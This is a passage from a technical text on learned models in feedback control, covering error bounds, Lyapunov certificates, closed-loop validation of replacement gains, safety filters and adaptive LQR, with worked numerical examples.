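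To predict several steps ahead, one usually feeds each prediction back into the model. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of how the error grows. Suppose the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$, and the model enlarges the distance between two states by a factor of at most $\ell$ per step. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies $e_{k+1} \le \ell\,e_k + \varepsilon$, so

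$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + \ell + \ell^2 + \dots + \ell^{k-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\ell = 1.1$, as for the one-state plant without control, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. Under the gain of −0.703, $\ell$ falls to 0.397 and the bound never exceeds 0.017. A model can therefore be useless for planning 50 inputs in advance and still be good enough for designing feedback. (The bound on $\varepsilon$ has to hold at every state the prediction visits.)

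Fitting a separate predictor for each future step avoids repeatedly feeding predictions back into the model. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for Koopman models, which use a linear equation to describe a list of nonlinear functions of the state. This requires more data, because each recording counts as a single sample. A hundred recordings of 40 steps contain 4,000 one-step transitions but only 100 samples for a 40-step predictor.

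### A certificate that allows for model error

A stability proof can use the one-step error directly. For a plant $f$ and a policy $\pi$, one common route has four steps:

1. Learn a model $\hat f$ from data.
2. Choose a region around the equilibrium and bound the error there: $\|f(x,\pi(x)) - \hat f(x,\pi(x))\| \le \varepsilon(x)$.
3. Find a Lyapunov function $V$ that decreases on the model under $\pi$.
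4. Check that the decrease exceeds the worst effect of the error at every state in the region.

If $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, the error can raise the next value of $V$ by at most $L_V\,\varepsilon(x)$. The condition in step 4 is therefore

$$V\big(\hat f(x,\pi(x))\big) - V(x) + L_V\,\varepsilon(x) < 0 .$$

In continuous time, the Lyapunov decrease condition becomes $\nabla V^\top \hat f + \|\nabla V\|\,\varepsilon < 0$. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Zhou and colleagues with extending neural Lyapunov design to unknown plants in this way.

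Take the cubic plant from the section on linear designs, $1.1x + x^3 + u$, with the gain −0.703. Suppose the learned model has this form and the true plant differs from it by at most 0.05 at any state. With $V = |x|$, the condition is

$$|x|\,(0.603 - x^2) > 0.05,$$

which holds for $|x|$ between 0.084 and 0.73. Every state that starts within 0.73 ends up within about 0.084 of zero. For errors above 0.18, the condition fails everywhere.

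The size of the gap also depends on the choice of $V$. With $V = x^2$ and a single $L_V$ for the whole range up to 0.78, the same error leaves a gap of 0.32 around zero instead of 0.084.

A constant error bound always leaves some gap around the equilibrium, because the decrease in $V$ goes to zero there and the bound does not. If the error is at most $0.05\,|x|$, the gap disappears and the certificate covers all $|x| < 0.74$.

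Linearising a learned model can give the wrong slope even when the model's values are accurate. If the model omits only a term $0.01\sin(100x)$ from the true plant, its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope at zero is wrong by 1. The closed loop then has a slope of 1.397 at zero and is unstable there, although the state eventually stays within about 0.017 of zero. A local linear analysis therefore needs a separate bound on the error in the model's derivatives.

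### Where the error bound comes from

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that such a guarantee is only as strong as the error bound, and treats finding that bound as a separate problem. The method for finding it differs for each class of model.

**Known functions.** When the model is a weighted sum of known functions, the engineer can bound the error in the weights with an ellipsoid, as for linear plants. Schoellig and colleagues warn that a Bayesian fit of the weights is overconfident if the list of functions is wrong. For example, if a friction term is missing, the ellipsoid can be narrow but centred on the wrong weights.

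**Gaussian processes and kernels.** These models rely on a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how similar the function's values at two states should be. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven Kernel-based Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees*, use a bound for noise-free data:

$$|\hat q(x) - q(x)| \le \sqrt{C^2 - y^\top M^{-1} y}\;\sqrt{k(x,x) - k_x^\top M^{-1} k_x}.$$

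Here $q$ is the unknown function, $y$ lists its recorded values, and $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the data points. The matrix $M$ holds the similarities among the data points, plus a small regularisation term on the diagonal. The second factor is the Gaussian process's standard deviation, which is small near data and rises to a fixed maximum far from it.

Computing the first factor requires assuming an upper bound $C$ on the function's norm, which measures how large and rough the function is. A negative value under the root means that $C$ is too small, but no finite data set can show that $C$ is large enough.

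The kernel's length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, is a more common weak point. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the usual practice of fitting it to the data and then treating it as exact when computing the bound. For a kernel with unit amplitude and one exact data point, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.5 from that point is 0.47 if the length scale is 1, but 0.10 if it is 5. Overestimating the length scale therefore makes the model look far more certain than the data justify.

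Including a physical model reduces prediction error far from the data. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) learns only the difference between the plant and a known nominal model. If the Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero, the combined prediction far from the data returns to the nominal model instead of to zero.

Valid bounds also differ in how useful they are. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tested the same safe-control algorithm with several bounds, all at 99.9% confidence, and the success rate was lowest with an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori.

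**Neural networks.** An ordinary network gives no error bound of its own. One remedy is to measure its error at test points and assume that neither the network nor the plant changes too quickly in between. If $e_{\max}$ is the largest measured error, $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest test point, and $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ limit how fast the plant and the network change, then

$$\varepsilon(x) = e_{\max} + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,d(x).$$

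The engineer can compute a value for $L_{\hat f}$ from the network's weights but has to assume one for $L_f$. A machine with hard contacts may have no finite $L_f$. The number of test points also becomes an obstacle as state variables are added. Keeping every state in a box from −1 to 1 within 0.05 of a test point along each axis takes 400 points for two state variables, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six.

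Another approach is to train several networks and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of missing data. This is useful, but it does not bound the model error, because networks with the same architecture and data can make the same wrong prediction.

Average errors are even less suitable. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the model error as an average, but its proof uses that average as an upper bound on the error at each state. An average error of 0.01 can mean an error of 1 on one per cent of the states, and an optimised controller may well visit those states. The proof also replaces the unknown derivative of the true dynamics with that of the learned model.

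A latent model's encoder discards part of the state, which adds an error that no bound on the latent prediction error can cover. If the discarded part is unstable, the plant diverges even when every latent prediction is accurate.

### A neural controller from noisy data

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) carries out all four steps for plants $\dot x = \Theta\,\phi(x,u)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of functions. The method learns the dynamics by estimating $\Theta$. Both the controller and $V$ are neural networks.

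Let $\Phi_0$ contain the recorded values of $\phi$ and let $\Phi_0^\dagger$ be its right inverse. If the noise matrix $D$ satisfies $DD^\top \preceq \Delta\Delta^\top$, the true weights are $\hat\Theta - D\,\Phi_0^\dagger$ for some such $D$. The controller is safe for all of them if, for one number $\alpha > 0$ and every nonzero state in the region,

$$2\,\nabla V^\top\hat\Theta\,\phi + \alpha\,\|\Delta^\top\nabla V\|^2 + \frac1\alpha\,\|\Phi_0^\dagger\phi\|^2 < 0 .$$

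The first term is twice the rate of change of $V$ on the model, and the other two bound twice the worst effect of the noise. Using the best $\alpha$ at each state would make the bound exact, so using a single value for the whole region loses some margin. Training adjusts $\alpha$ together with the two networks.

Training only enforces the inequality at sampled states. To check the states in between, the researchers use dReal, a solver that divides the region into small boxes. For each box, it computes an interval that contains every value the left-hand side takes there. If the whole interval is negative, the box passes. Otherwise, the solver divides it further. If a very small box still fails, the researchers add nearby states to the training data and retrain.

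Close to the equilibrium, every interval contains zero, so this method cannot succeed there. A separate analysis covers a small ball around the equilibrium, using the linearised closed loop and a quadratic Lyapunov function. Because the noise affects only the weights of known smooth functions, the same noise limit also covers the slopes. The ball must be small enough that a state entering it cannot leave the region where the quadratic function decreases.

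They tested the method on three simulated plants. In the table, each variable is scaled so that the region runs from −1 to 1.

| Plant | Samples | Noise in the data | Radius of the ball | Largest radius allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 300 | none | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation | 50 | none | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum | 50 | up to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The pendulum's region covers angles up to 180° in either direction and speeds up to 2 radians per second. The guaranteed region of attraction is a level set of $V$ inside it. The levitation controller's last layer limits its output to within 2 volts of the equilibrium voltage, but the pendulum controller has no torque limit.

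The tests were easier than a real experiment because the samples came from states drawn uniformly over the whole region, with direct measurements of $\dot x$. A real pendulum would have to visit all those states. The local analysis bounds the second derivatives using a dense set of sampled points, so that part of the certificate is not a strict proof.

More data made certification harder because the pendulum's limit grows with the length of the record, like the hard noise limits in the section on robust design. The largest allowed ball shrank as the limit grew, but Hu and colleagues could still certify a controller with 1,000 samples.

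### Feedback from a learned encoder

In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) learned the dynamics of a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections, 40 states and one input. This system is too large for a box-by-box check. Near the upright position, it has one unstable mode, which grows by 12.9% every 0.05 seconds.

The encoder compresses the 40 states into four numbers. Linearising both the encoder and the latent model at the upright position gives a linear model, and LQR gives a gain $K$ for it. The controller is $u = KE_0x$, where $E_0$ is the encoder's derivative at that point, so it is a linear gain on the full state.

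Whether a controller designed from a learned latent model stabilizes the plant depends on the training objective. A common choice, the forward loss, measures only how well the model predicts the future latent state. Consider a plant with two separate states, one growing by 10% per step and the other halving. An encoder that keeps only the second state allows perfect latent predictions, but no gain on its output can stop the first from growing. Lutkus and colleagues prove that for a broad class of unstable linear plants, the forward loss has perfect solutions of this kind, however many steps ahead the model predicts.

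The alternative backward loss also requires a decoder to reconstruct the full state at every step of the prediction. A missing unstable mode then causes an error that persists or grows, while a missing stable mode soon stops mattering. For linear plants, a long enough prediction provably leads to a stabilising controller. A single step may not be enough, because in one family of two-state plants with strong coupling, no gain that stabilises the one-step latent model also stabilises the plant.

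When the model was trained with the backward loss, the nonlinear arm returned upright from a position with sections bent by up to 122° and the tip 70 centimetres to the side. When the model was trained with the forward loss, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

Another experiment compared linear latent models with neural networks, using 2,000 recordings of the nonlinear arm in each data set. With recordings of 20 steps, the linear model estimated the unstable eigenvalue with a relative error of 0.7%. With 40 steps, by which time the arm had fallen over in about half of the recordings, the error was 6%, and the resulting gain failed to stabilise even the linearised arm. Larger starting movements caused failures even at 20 steps. The linear model gave a stabilising gain for all five data sets when the movements were small, but for only one of five when they were ten times larger.

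In the 40-step case, the linear encoder still found the unstable direction, but the latent dynamics were wrong because they had to fit one growth rate to both the start and the end of a fall. This is the wrong-slope problem from the previous sections, in 40 dimensions. The neural network represented the curvature separately, so its linearisation stayed accurate. Its gain stabilised the arm from every tested start, with the tip up to almost 80° from upright.

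When the data covered only small movements, a controller using the full nonlinear encoder, $u = KE(x)$, worked less well than one using only the linear part of the learned model, probably because the network extrapolated poorly.

Training was harder when the system had several unstable modes. On a linearised arm with three of them, training with standard initialisation never found all three in 80 runs at any recording length. It found all three every time when the initial latent dynamics were set to the growth rate of the data and held there for the first 500 training steps. All these tests assumed measurements of all 40 states. The evidence for the nonlinear arm comes from simulation, without a certificate.

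### A linear gain with a learned correction

If a linear gain works near the equilibrium but fails further out, a learned term can take over where it fails. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, do this for plants $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ with known dynamics. For a single input, their controller is

$$u = Kx - \frac{b(x)}{b(x)^2 + \epsilon}\,\max\{h(x), 0\},$$

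where $K$ is the LQR gain and $b = \nabla V^\top g$ measures how strongly the input affects the learned function $V$. The term $h$ is the amount by which the linear gain falls short of a required decrease in $V$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Close to the equilibrium the correction shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance, so it does not change the linearised loop. Local stability therefore follows from the Riccati equation, whatever the networks have learned.

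One test plant obeyed $\ddot q + 0.2\,\dot q = q + q^3 + u$, with position $q$ and velocity $\dot q$ as its states. The simulations started from 12 states inside the training region and 12 outside it. Two of the controllers used the quadratic function from the Riccati equation as $V$. One computed the input with Sontag's formula, and the other chose the smallest input that makes $V$ decrease at a set rate.

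| Controller | Stabilised, inside | Stabilised, outside | Median input energy | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR alone | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Quadratic $V$, Sontag's formula | 12 | 12 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| Quadratic $V$, smallest input | 12 | 12 | 18.8 | 9.9 |
| Learned $V$ and correction | 12 | 12 | 16.9 | 18.1 |

The last two columns include only successful runs from inside the region, so the LQR figures cover only the four easiest starts. The correction enlarges the range of the linear gain, but on this plant a quadratic $V$ does so equally well without training.

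On a second plant, the Van der Pol oscillator, an aggressive version of the learned controller settled in 6 seconds with a peak input of 8,614, while LQR took 15 seconds with a peak of 17. A gentler version of the learned controller took 12.6 seconds with a peak of 29.

Inputs of that size would be a serious problem if the dynamics were learned instead of known, because the error in $g$ is multiplied by the input and no data set is likely to contain inputs in the thousands. The proof of global stability requires the learned decrease rate to exceed the remaining mismatch outside a small ball. With a learned model, the rate would have to exceed the mismatch plus the model error. Pauli and Barreau did not formally verify even the original condition. On a grid, it failed only near the origin, where the linear gain takes over.

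### Compared with a local linear design

| Design | Dynamics | States | Check beyond the linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Learned weights of known functions | 2 or 3 | Solver over the whole region outside a small ball |
| Lutkus and colleagues | Learned | 40 | Simulation |
| Pauli and Barreau | Known | 2 | Grid and simulation |

For a local linear design, the stability check is a single eigenvalue calculation, which takes a fraction of a second even with 40 state variables. A solver that divides the region into boxes may need exponentially more boxes as state variables are added, and Hu and colleagues list this growth as a problem for future work. Random testing scales better. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) uses a learned Lyapunov function only to guide training and then tests the closed loop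 by simulation. These tests support a high-probability claim about initial states like those tested, but not a claim about every state.

An engineer can still use a linear controller with a nonlinear model. Applying the certificate above to an existing linear gain leaves only $V$ to find, and the engineer can move to a neural controller if the certified region is too small. Changing the linear gain may also be easier than improving the model. On the cubic plant, the low-effort gain of −0.191 has no certificate with $V = |x|$ once the model error exceeds 0.011, while the gain of −0.703 allows errors up to 0.18. If the error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, getting the same benefit from more data would take about 290 times as many experiments.

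## Testing a new controller before and during switch-on

A certificate holds only under its assumptions, so engineers test a new controller before they connect it and again while it takes over. They need to detect a controller that is stable on the model but unstable on the plant. Suppose the one-state plant currently runs with a gain of −0.703, and an engineer who wants to save energy has computed the low-effort gain of −0.191 from a model with $\hat a = 1.1$ and $\hat b = 1$. The true $a$ is 1.2, so the new closed-loop coefficient is 0.909 on the model but 1.009 on the plant.

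### Checks on the computer

The easiest check uses existing data to compare the plant's closed-loop coefficient with the model's prediction. Under the current gain, the model predicts 0.397, while the plant's coefficient is 0.497. Regressing each state on the previous one over 1,000 steps of normal operation estimates the plant's coefficient with a standard error of 0.027, so the mismatch is easy to detect. Passing the check is weaker evidence about the model than failing it, because plants with different $a$ and $b$ can behave identically under one gain.

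The engineer can then compute the spectral radius under the new gain for every bootstrap model, not just the best estimate. If $\hat a$ has a standard error of 0.05 and $b$ is known, about 3% of the bootstrap models have an $a$ above 1.191, where the new gain fails. The gain also narrowly fails a stricter, worst-case test that allows errors of up to 0.1, because the small-gain condition requires the error to stay below $1 - 0.909 = 0.091$.

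Simulations should include whatever the design left out, and delay is the easiest to add. On the model with $a = 1.1$, the minimum variance gain of −1.1 brings the state to rest in one step, but if the input arrives one step late, it produces an oscillation that grows by 4.9% per step. The current gain of −0.703 tolerates one step of delay but not two. The low-effort gain tolerates both, although it is the most sensitive of the three to an error in $a$, so controllers should be tested for both delay and errors in $a$. The simulations should also include the actuator's limits and lag, and start from the largest disturbance expected in operation, because eigenvalues do not depend on the size of the disturbance.

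### Redesigning without losing the test

If a designer redesigns a gain because it failed on some of the sampled models, those models no longer provide an independent test. The usual remedy is to hold back part of the data for testing, which leaves less data for the design.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses all the data both to design the controller and to certify it. The engineer supplies $N$ data points, any design algorithm and a property to certify. Here, each data point could be a sampled model and the property a spectral radius below 0.98.

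1. Start with an empty training set and any initial gain.
2. Test the gain on every model outside the training set. If all of them pass, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the model with the worst result into the training set, redesign the gain on that set and return to step 2.

If the training set ends up with $k$ models, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the final gain fails on a new model with probability at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

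$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}}\binom{N-j}{k} = \frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k} .$$

With 500 models and a final training set of five, the bound is 2.8% at 95% confidence. Getting the same bound from held-back data would require holding back about 106 models, all of which would have to pass. If the training set grows to 20, the bound rises to 7%. With a training set of five and much higher confidence ($\delta = 10^{-6}$), the bound rises only to 5.7%.

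The proof places no restrictions on the design algorithm, but the data points must be independent draws from one distribution. Sampled models or separate machines can meet this condition, but successive steps of one recording do not. The engineer must also be able to calculate how the new gain would perform on each data point, which usually requires a model. If the data points are bootstrap models, the 2.8% applies to the bootstrap's distribution, and the real plant may lie outside it.

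### Testing a replacement on data from the current loop

Engineers can use data from the running loop to test whether a replacement controller will stabilise the plant, without a model of the plant and without switching the replacement on. *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) presents such a test for linear plants that do not change over time. The current controller must be known and must already stabilise the plant.

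For a state feedback gain, the experiment adds a known signal $r$ to the input, so that $u = K_0x + r$. The engineer then computes

$$e(t) = u(t) - K_1x(t),$$

the difference between the actual input and the one that the new gain $K_1$ would have applied. For the one-state plant, with old and new closed-loop coefficients $c_0$ and $c_1$, the response from $r$ to $e$ is

$$T(z) = \frac{z - c_1}{z - c_0}.$$

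The new coefficient appears in the numerator. The response is stable because the old loop is, so the experiment is safe. The inverse of the response has a pole at $c_1$, so the inverse is stable exactly when the new loop would be. Dehghani and colleagues prove this equivalence for linear plants and controllers of any order, with $e$ computed by stable filters derived from the two controllers.

The simplest version of the test holds $r$ constant at 1 and waits for $e$ to settle at $T(1) = (1-c_1)/(1-c_0)$. In the example this is −0.018, and the negative sign rules out the new gain. If $a$ really were 1.1, the value would be 0.15. A positive value does not prove stability. For example, a gain of −2.3 passes the test even though it gives an unstable coefficient of −1.1 on the plant.

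Disturbances that die out do not affect the settled value, but process noise does, so the engineer has to average over it. If the noise has a tenth of the amplitude of $r$, −0.018 is two standard errors below zero after about 130 steps. If the noise is as large as $r$, this takes about 13,000 steps.

A second version of the test can also confirm stability. The engineer measures the phase of $T$ over a range of frequencies, and the new loop is stable exactly when the total phase change from zero to infinite frequency is zero. With one input, in continuous time, measurements can stop at the frequency beyond which $|T - 1|$ stays below 1, because the curve of $T$ can no longer circle the origin. The engineer needs a rough idea of the loop's bandwidth to choose this frequency. Smaller controller changes generally need a shorter range.

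Dehghani and colleagues tried both versions in simulation. On a plant with two inputs, the constant-signal test rejected a controller that would have left the loop with three unstable poles. On a plant with one input, that test did not rule out the proposed controller, and the phase test confirmed that the controller would stabilise the loop. That result would have held even with measurement errors of about 3 decibels (a factor of 1.4) in amplitude and 30° in phase.

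Trangbaek's *Safe LPV Controller Switching* extended the method to plants that vary with a measured parameter and counted how often it gave the wrong answer. The simulated plant was unstable without control, and the candidate controllers were weaker versions of the current feedback gain. Each of the 50 experiments had 2,000 samples.

| Candidate's strength | Stabilises the plant | Passed on an identified plant model | Passed the closed-loop test with an error margin |
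|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | yes | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 70% | yes | 45 | 49 |
| 55% | no | 40 | 4 |
| 40% | no | 34 | 0 |

The usual method, which fits a plant model and checks the new loop on it, passed destabilising controllers most of the time. But the closed-loop test needed its error margin, without which it passed every candidate in every experiment. The margin applies the small-gain condition to the error in the estimated response, and Trangbaek concedes that the way of estimating this error is not fully valid for a plant that varies.

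### Why short trials mislead

With a closed-loop coefficient of 1.009, a deviation takes about 77 steps to double. In a 50-step trial it grows by less than 60%, which is easy to miss among the noise. The table shows the ratio of the state's standard deviation to the noise's for loops that start from rest. The last column gives the chance that a line fitted to the unstable loop's record has a slope below 1.

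| Steps | Coefficient 0.99 | Coefficient 1.009 | Unstable loop looks stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 57% |
| 200 | 7.0 | 44 | 25% |
| 500 | 7.1 | 660 | 3% |

After 50 steps, the fitted growth rate misclassifies the loop's stability more than half the time. The reason is that, for a record that starts from rest, the fitted rate is below 1, indicating stability, exactly when the square of the final state is smaller than the sum of the squared changes from step to step. An unstable loop meets this condition whenever noise happens to bring the state back near zero at the end of the record.

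A longer trial gives a more precise estimate of the slope. Running 500 steps takes five seconds on a machine sampled 100 times a second, but more than eight hours on a process sampled once a minute. The engineer can instead start from a deliberate deviation, so that the signal is much larger than the noise. Starting at 30 times the noise's standard deviation reduces the standard error of the slope after 50 steps to about 0.004, so a slope of 1.009 is more than two standard errors above 1. The deviation has to stay within the range where the plant is nearly linear. With several states, the engineer can fit the whole closed-loop matrix and compute its spectral radius.

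Some warning signs need no fit:

- Variance that rises from one stretch of the record to the next. At 1.009 it eventually grows about sixfold every 100 steps.
- A state much larger than the model predicts, even if it is not visibly growing. The model with $a = 1.1$ predicts a standard deviation of 2.4 times the noise's. After 50 steps, the unstable loop has a 42% chance of being more than three times that far out.
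- Oscillation with growing peaks, which often points to a delay or an overly strong gain. With the gain of −0.703 and two steps of delay, each peak is about 70% higher than the one before.

### Moving to the new gain in steps

An engineer can collect this evidence at less risk by changing the gain gradually. In the example, raising the gain from −0.703 to −0.191 in four equal steps gives coefficients of 0.625, 0.753, 0.881 and 1.009 on the plant. At the third step, the model predicts 0.781 rather than 0.881. With 400 time steps of data, the standard error is 0.024, so the mismatch is obvious while the loop is still stable. The coefficient has risen by about 0.13 at each step, which suggests that the last step would bring it to about 1.

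With more states, the intermediate gains need their own checks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that a fixed blend of two stabilising gains can be unstable. When there are as many independent inputs as states, and at least two of each, almost any gain has a stabilising partner for which a given blend fails. Take a plant with $B = I$ and two gains that give the two closed loops from the section on robust design, with 0.5 twice on the diagonal and a 2 in opposite corners. Both are stable, but every blend with between 7% and 93% of the second gain is unstable. (With a single input and at most two states, this cannot happen.)

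Jumping straight from one gain to the other avoids the unstable blends. A single jump between stabilising gains is harmless in the long run, but repeated jumps can cause instability if they are too frequent. Alternating between these two gains at every step makes the state diverge, as shown in the section on nonlinear plants. Holding each gain for four steps still lets some states grow by 0.8% every eight steps, while holding each for five shrinks the state by at least 60% every ten steps.

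Li and colleagues avoid repeated switching by never increasing the weight on the untested policy. Their controller starts with full weight on that policy and shifts towards a linear controller until the state comes to rest or the weight reaches zero. The stability proof requires the plant's nonlinearity to be small. In simulations of a pole on a cart, two pretrained neural policies became unstable when the pole started at a large angle. The adaptive blend kept the pole upright, even though its linear controller was designed from a model with errors of about 50% in mass and length.

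### Falling back on a trusted policy

A trial also needs a stopping rule. In *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, Lu and Mo (2022) analyse a simple one for linear plants. The controller applies the new gain $K_1$ until $\|(K_1 - K_0)x\|$ reaches a threshold $M$, then returns to the trusted gain $K_0$ for a fixed number of steps before trying $K_1$ again.

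This keeps the average cost finite even if $K_1$ is destabilising. The input always has the form $K_0x + d$, where $d$ is zero during the fallback and smaller than $M$ otherwise, so the plant behaves like the trusted loop with a bounded disturbance. In the example, with $M$ at five times the noise's standard deviation, $d$ can move the state by at most about ten times that standard deviation.

The threshold must also be high enough to avoid false alarms. With the same $M$, the fallback starts when the state reaches 9.8 times the noise's standard deviation. If the model were right, the state would be that far out in roughly one step in 20,000. On the real plant, most trials would reach the limit within 100 steps. Two fallbacks in quick succession are therefore strong evidence against the new gain, and it would be sensible to end the trial after the second.

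Lu and Mo prove that, for a stabilising $K_1$ and Gaussian noise, the performance loss from unnecessary fallbacks vanishes extremely fast as $M$ grows. For noise with heavier tails, their bound on this loss falls only as $1/M$. They also simulated a simplified chemical process with eight states and four inputs, using a gain that gave a spectral radius of about 1.01. The state grew exponentially without the rule but stayed bounded with it.

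The length of the fallback also matters. In *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, Lu and Mo (2022) tested an earlier rule based on the size of the state, using a two-state plant while the controller gain was still being learned. With a one-step fallback, the state oscillated around the threshold. With a 30-step fallback, one fallback was enough because the learned gain had improved by the time it was used again.

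These proofs assume that the trusted gain works from any state. On a real machine, the threshold has to lie inside that gain's region of attraction. If the input in the example cannot exceed 1, no controller can bring the plant with $a = 1.2$ back from beyond 5, so a fallback that starts at 9.8 is too late.

### Safety filters

A fallback rule reacts to the present state. A predictive safety filter looks ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place it between the new controller and the plant. At each step, it solves

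$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{new}}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = \hat f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_0 = x(t),$$

with every predicted state and input inside its limits and the last state $x_N$ inside a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter applies $u_0$. If the proposed input $u_{\text{new}}$ leaves a safe way back, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that restores one. If the problem has no solution at some step, the filter follows the rest of its last successful plan and then hands over to the terminal controller.

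Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a related method that needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup policy from the state that the proposed input would lead to. If the simulation breaks a limit, the backup policy takes over immediately.

Both methods depend on the model. Suppose the filter uses $\hat a = 1.1$, the input limit is 1 and the state has to stay below 9. At $x = 4.8$, the new controller outputs an input of zero. The filter predicts a next state of 5.28, from which the input could easily bring the state back according to the model, so it lets the zero input through. The real plant moves to 5.76, where even the full input can no longer bring the state back.

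The remedy is to tighten the limits by the largest possible prediction error, which usually grows with each step of the plan. For linear plants, the error in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ multiplies the state and input, so a margin that covers their whole permitted range can be much larger than necessary. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) reduces the margin by computing it from the size of the current state. Every such margin still requires a bound on the model error, which is usually unavailable in practice according to *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025). Its method adjusts the margin during operation and monitors costly constraint violations to decide when to relearn it. I would use this method only where an occasional violation does no serious harm.

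Flexible models add the risk that the filter itself finds a plan through states where the predictions are wrong. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, attribute frequent failures of an earlier neural-network filter to this. Their filter uses several networks and computes, for each predicted step, the ratio

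$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance between the networks' predictions}},$$

averaged over the states. It accepts only plans on which this ratio stays above a threshold. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone with 12 states, the new filter led to fewer violations than the earlier one, with the clearest improvement on the cart and the drone. The learned controllers performed about as well as without a filter.

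The formal guarantee assumes that the networks have negligible bias wherever the ratio is high, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. It also requires bounds on the noise and on how quickly the dynamics change. The version in these simulations left out the linearisation error and the feedback that limits the spread of predictions. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold with these simplifications.

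A working filter keeps the plant within its limits but does not make the new gain stabilising. If the gain is destabilising, the state repeatedly drifts outwards until the filter pushes it back, and an operator who watches only the limits will not notice the problem. The engineer should therefore record how often and by how much the filter changes the input. Frequent changes near the equilibrium, where a stabilising gain should need none, are a reason to return to the old controller.

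## Re-estimating the model while the controller runs

Every step a new controller runs adds data that the engineer can use to improve the model. The usual loop is to run the current gain, refit $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ to the longer record, compute a new gain and repeat. Control engineers call this adaptive control. It can improve performance as data accumulate, and it lets the controller adjust when the plant wears or its load changes. But a bad estimate now affects the plant immediately, often without anyone checking the new gain first.

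### Good control produces poor data

A gain that works well keeps the state small and makes the input an exact function of the state. Data collected this way can be used to estimate $A + BK$ but not $A$ and $B$ separately, as the section on collecting data showed. An adaptive controller can therefore settle on a wrong model that keeps fitting the data it collects.

The one-state plant with $a = 1.1$, $b = 1$ and $q = r = 1$ has an optimal gain of −0.703. If the current estimates are $\hat a = 0.813$ and $\hat b = 0.427$, the optimal gain for the model is −0.5, and the model predicts a closed-loop coefficient of 0.6. The plant's coefficient under that gain is also 0.6, so new data fit the model and the gain never changes. The average cost stays 10% above the optimum. Vignola and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Polderman that self-tuning LQ controllers generally converge to the optimal gain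 only if they identify the true parameters.

### The online LQR algorithm

The standard remedy is to keep adding exploration noise but to reduce it over time. Wang and Janson (2022), in *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics*, analyse a simple version. The engineer supplies a gain $K_0$ that already stabilises the plant and an upper limit $C_K$ on the size of the optimal gain. At each step $t$ the algorithm does the following:

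1. Fit $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares to all the data so far.
2. If the estimated model is stabilisable, solve its Riccati equation for a gain $\hat K_t$. Otherwise use $K_0$.
3. If the state exceeds a limit proportional to $\log t$, or the gain exceeds one set by $C_K$, use $K_0$ for this step.
4. Apply $u(t) = \hat K_t x(t) + \eta(t)$, where the exploration noise $\eta(t)$ has variance $\sigma_\eta^2/\sqrt t$.

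After 10,000 steps, the exploration noise has a tenth of its original standard deviation. The total variance injected over $T$ steps is about $2\sigma_\eta^2\sqrt T$. Wang and Janson show that the excitation matrix $G$ grows like $T$ in the directions that the closed loop excites by itself, but only like $\sqrt T$ in the others. The error in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. In the one-state example, if the exploration noise starts as large as the process noise, the standard error of $\hat b$ after 10,000 steps is roughly 0.07. Constant exploration noise would have reduced it to 0.01.

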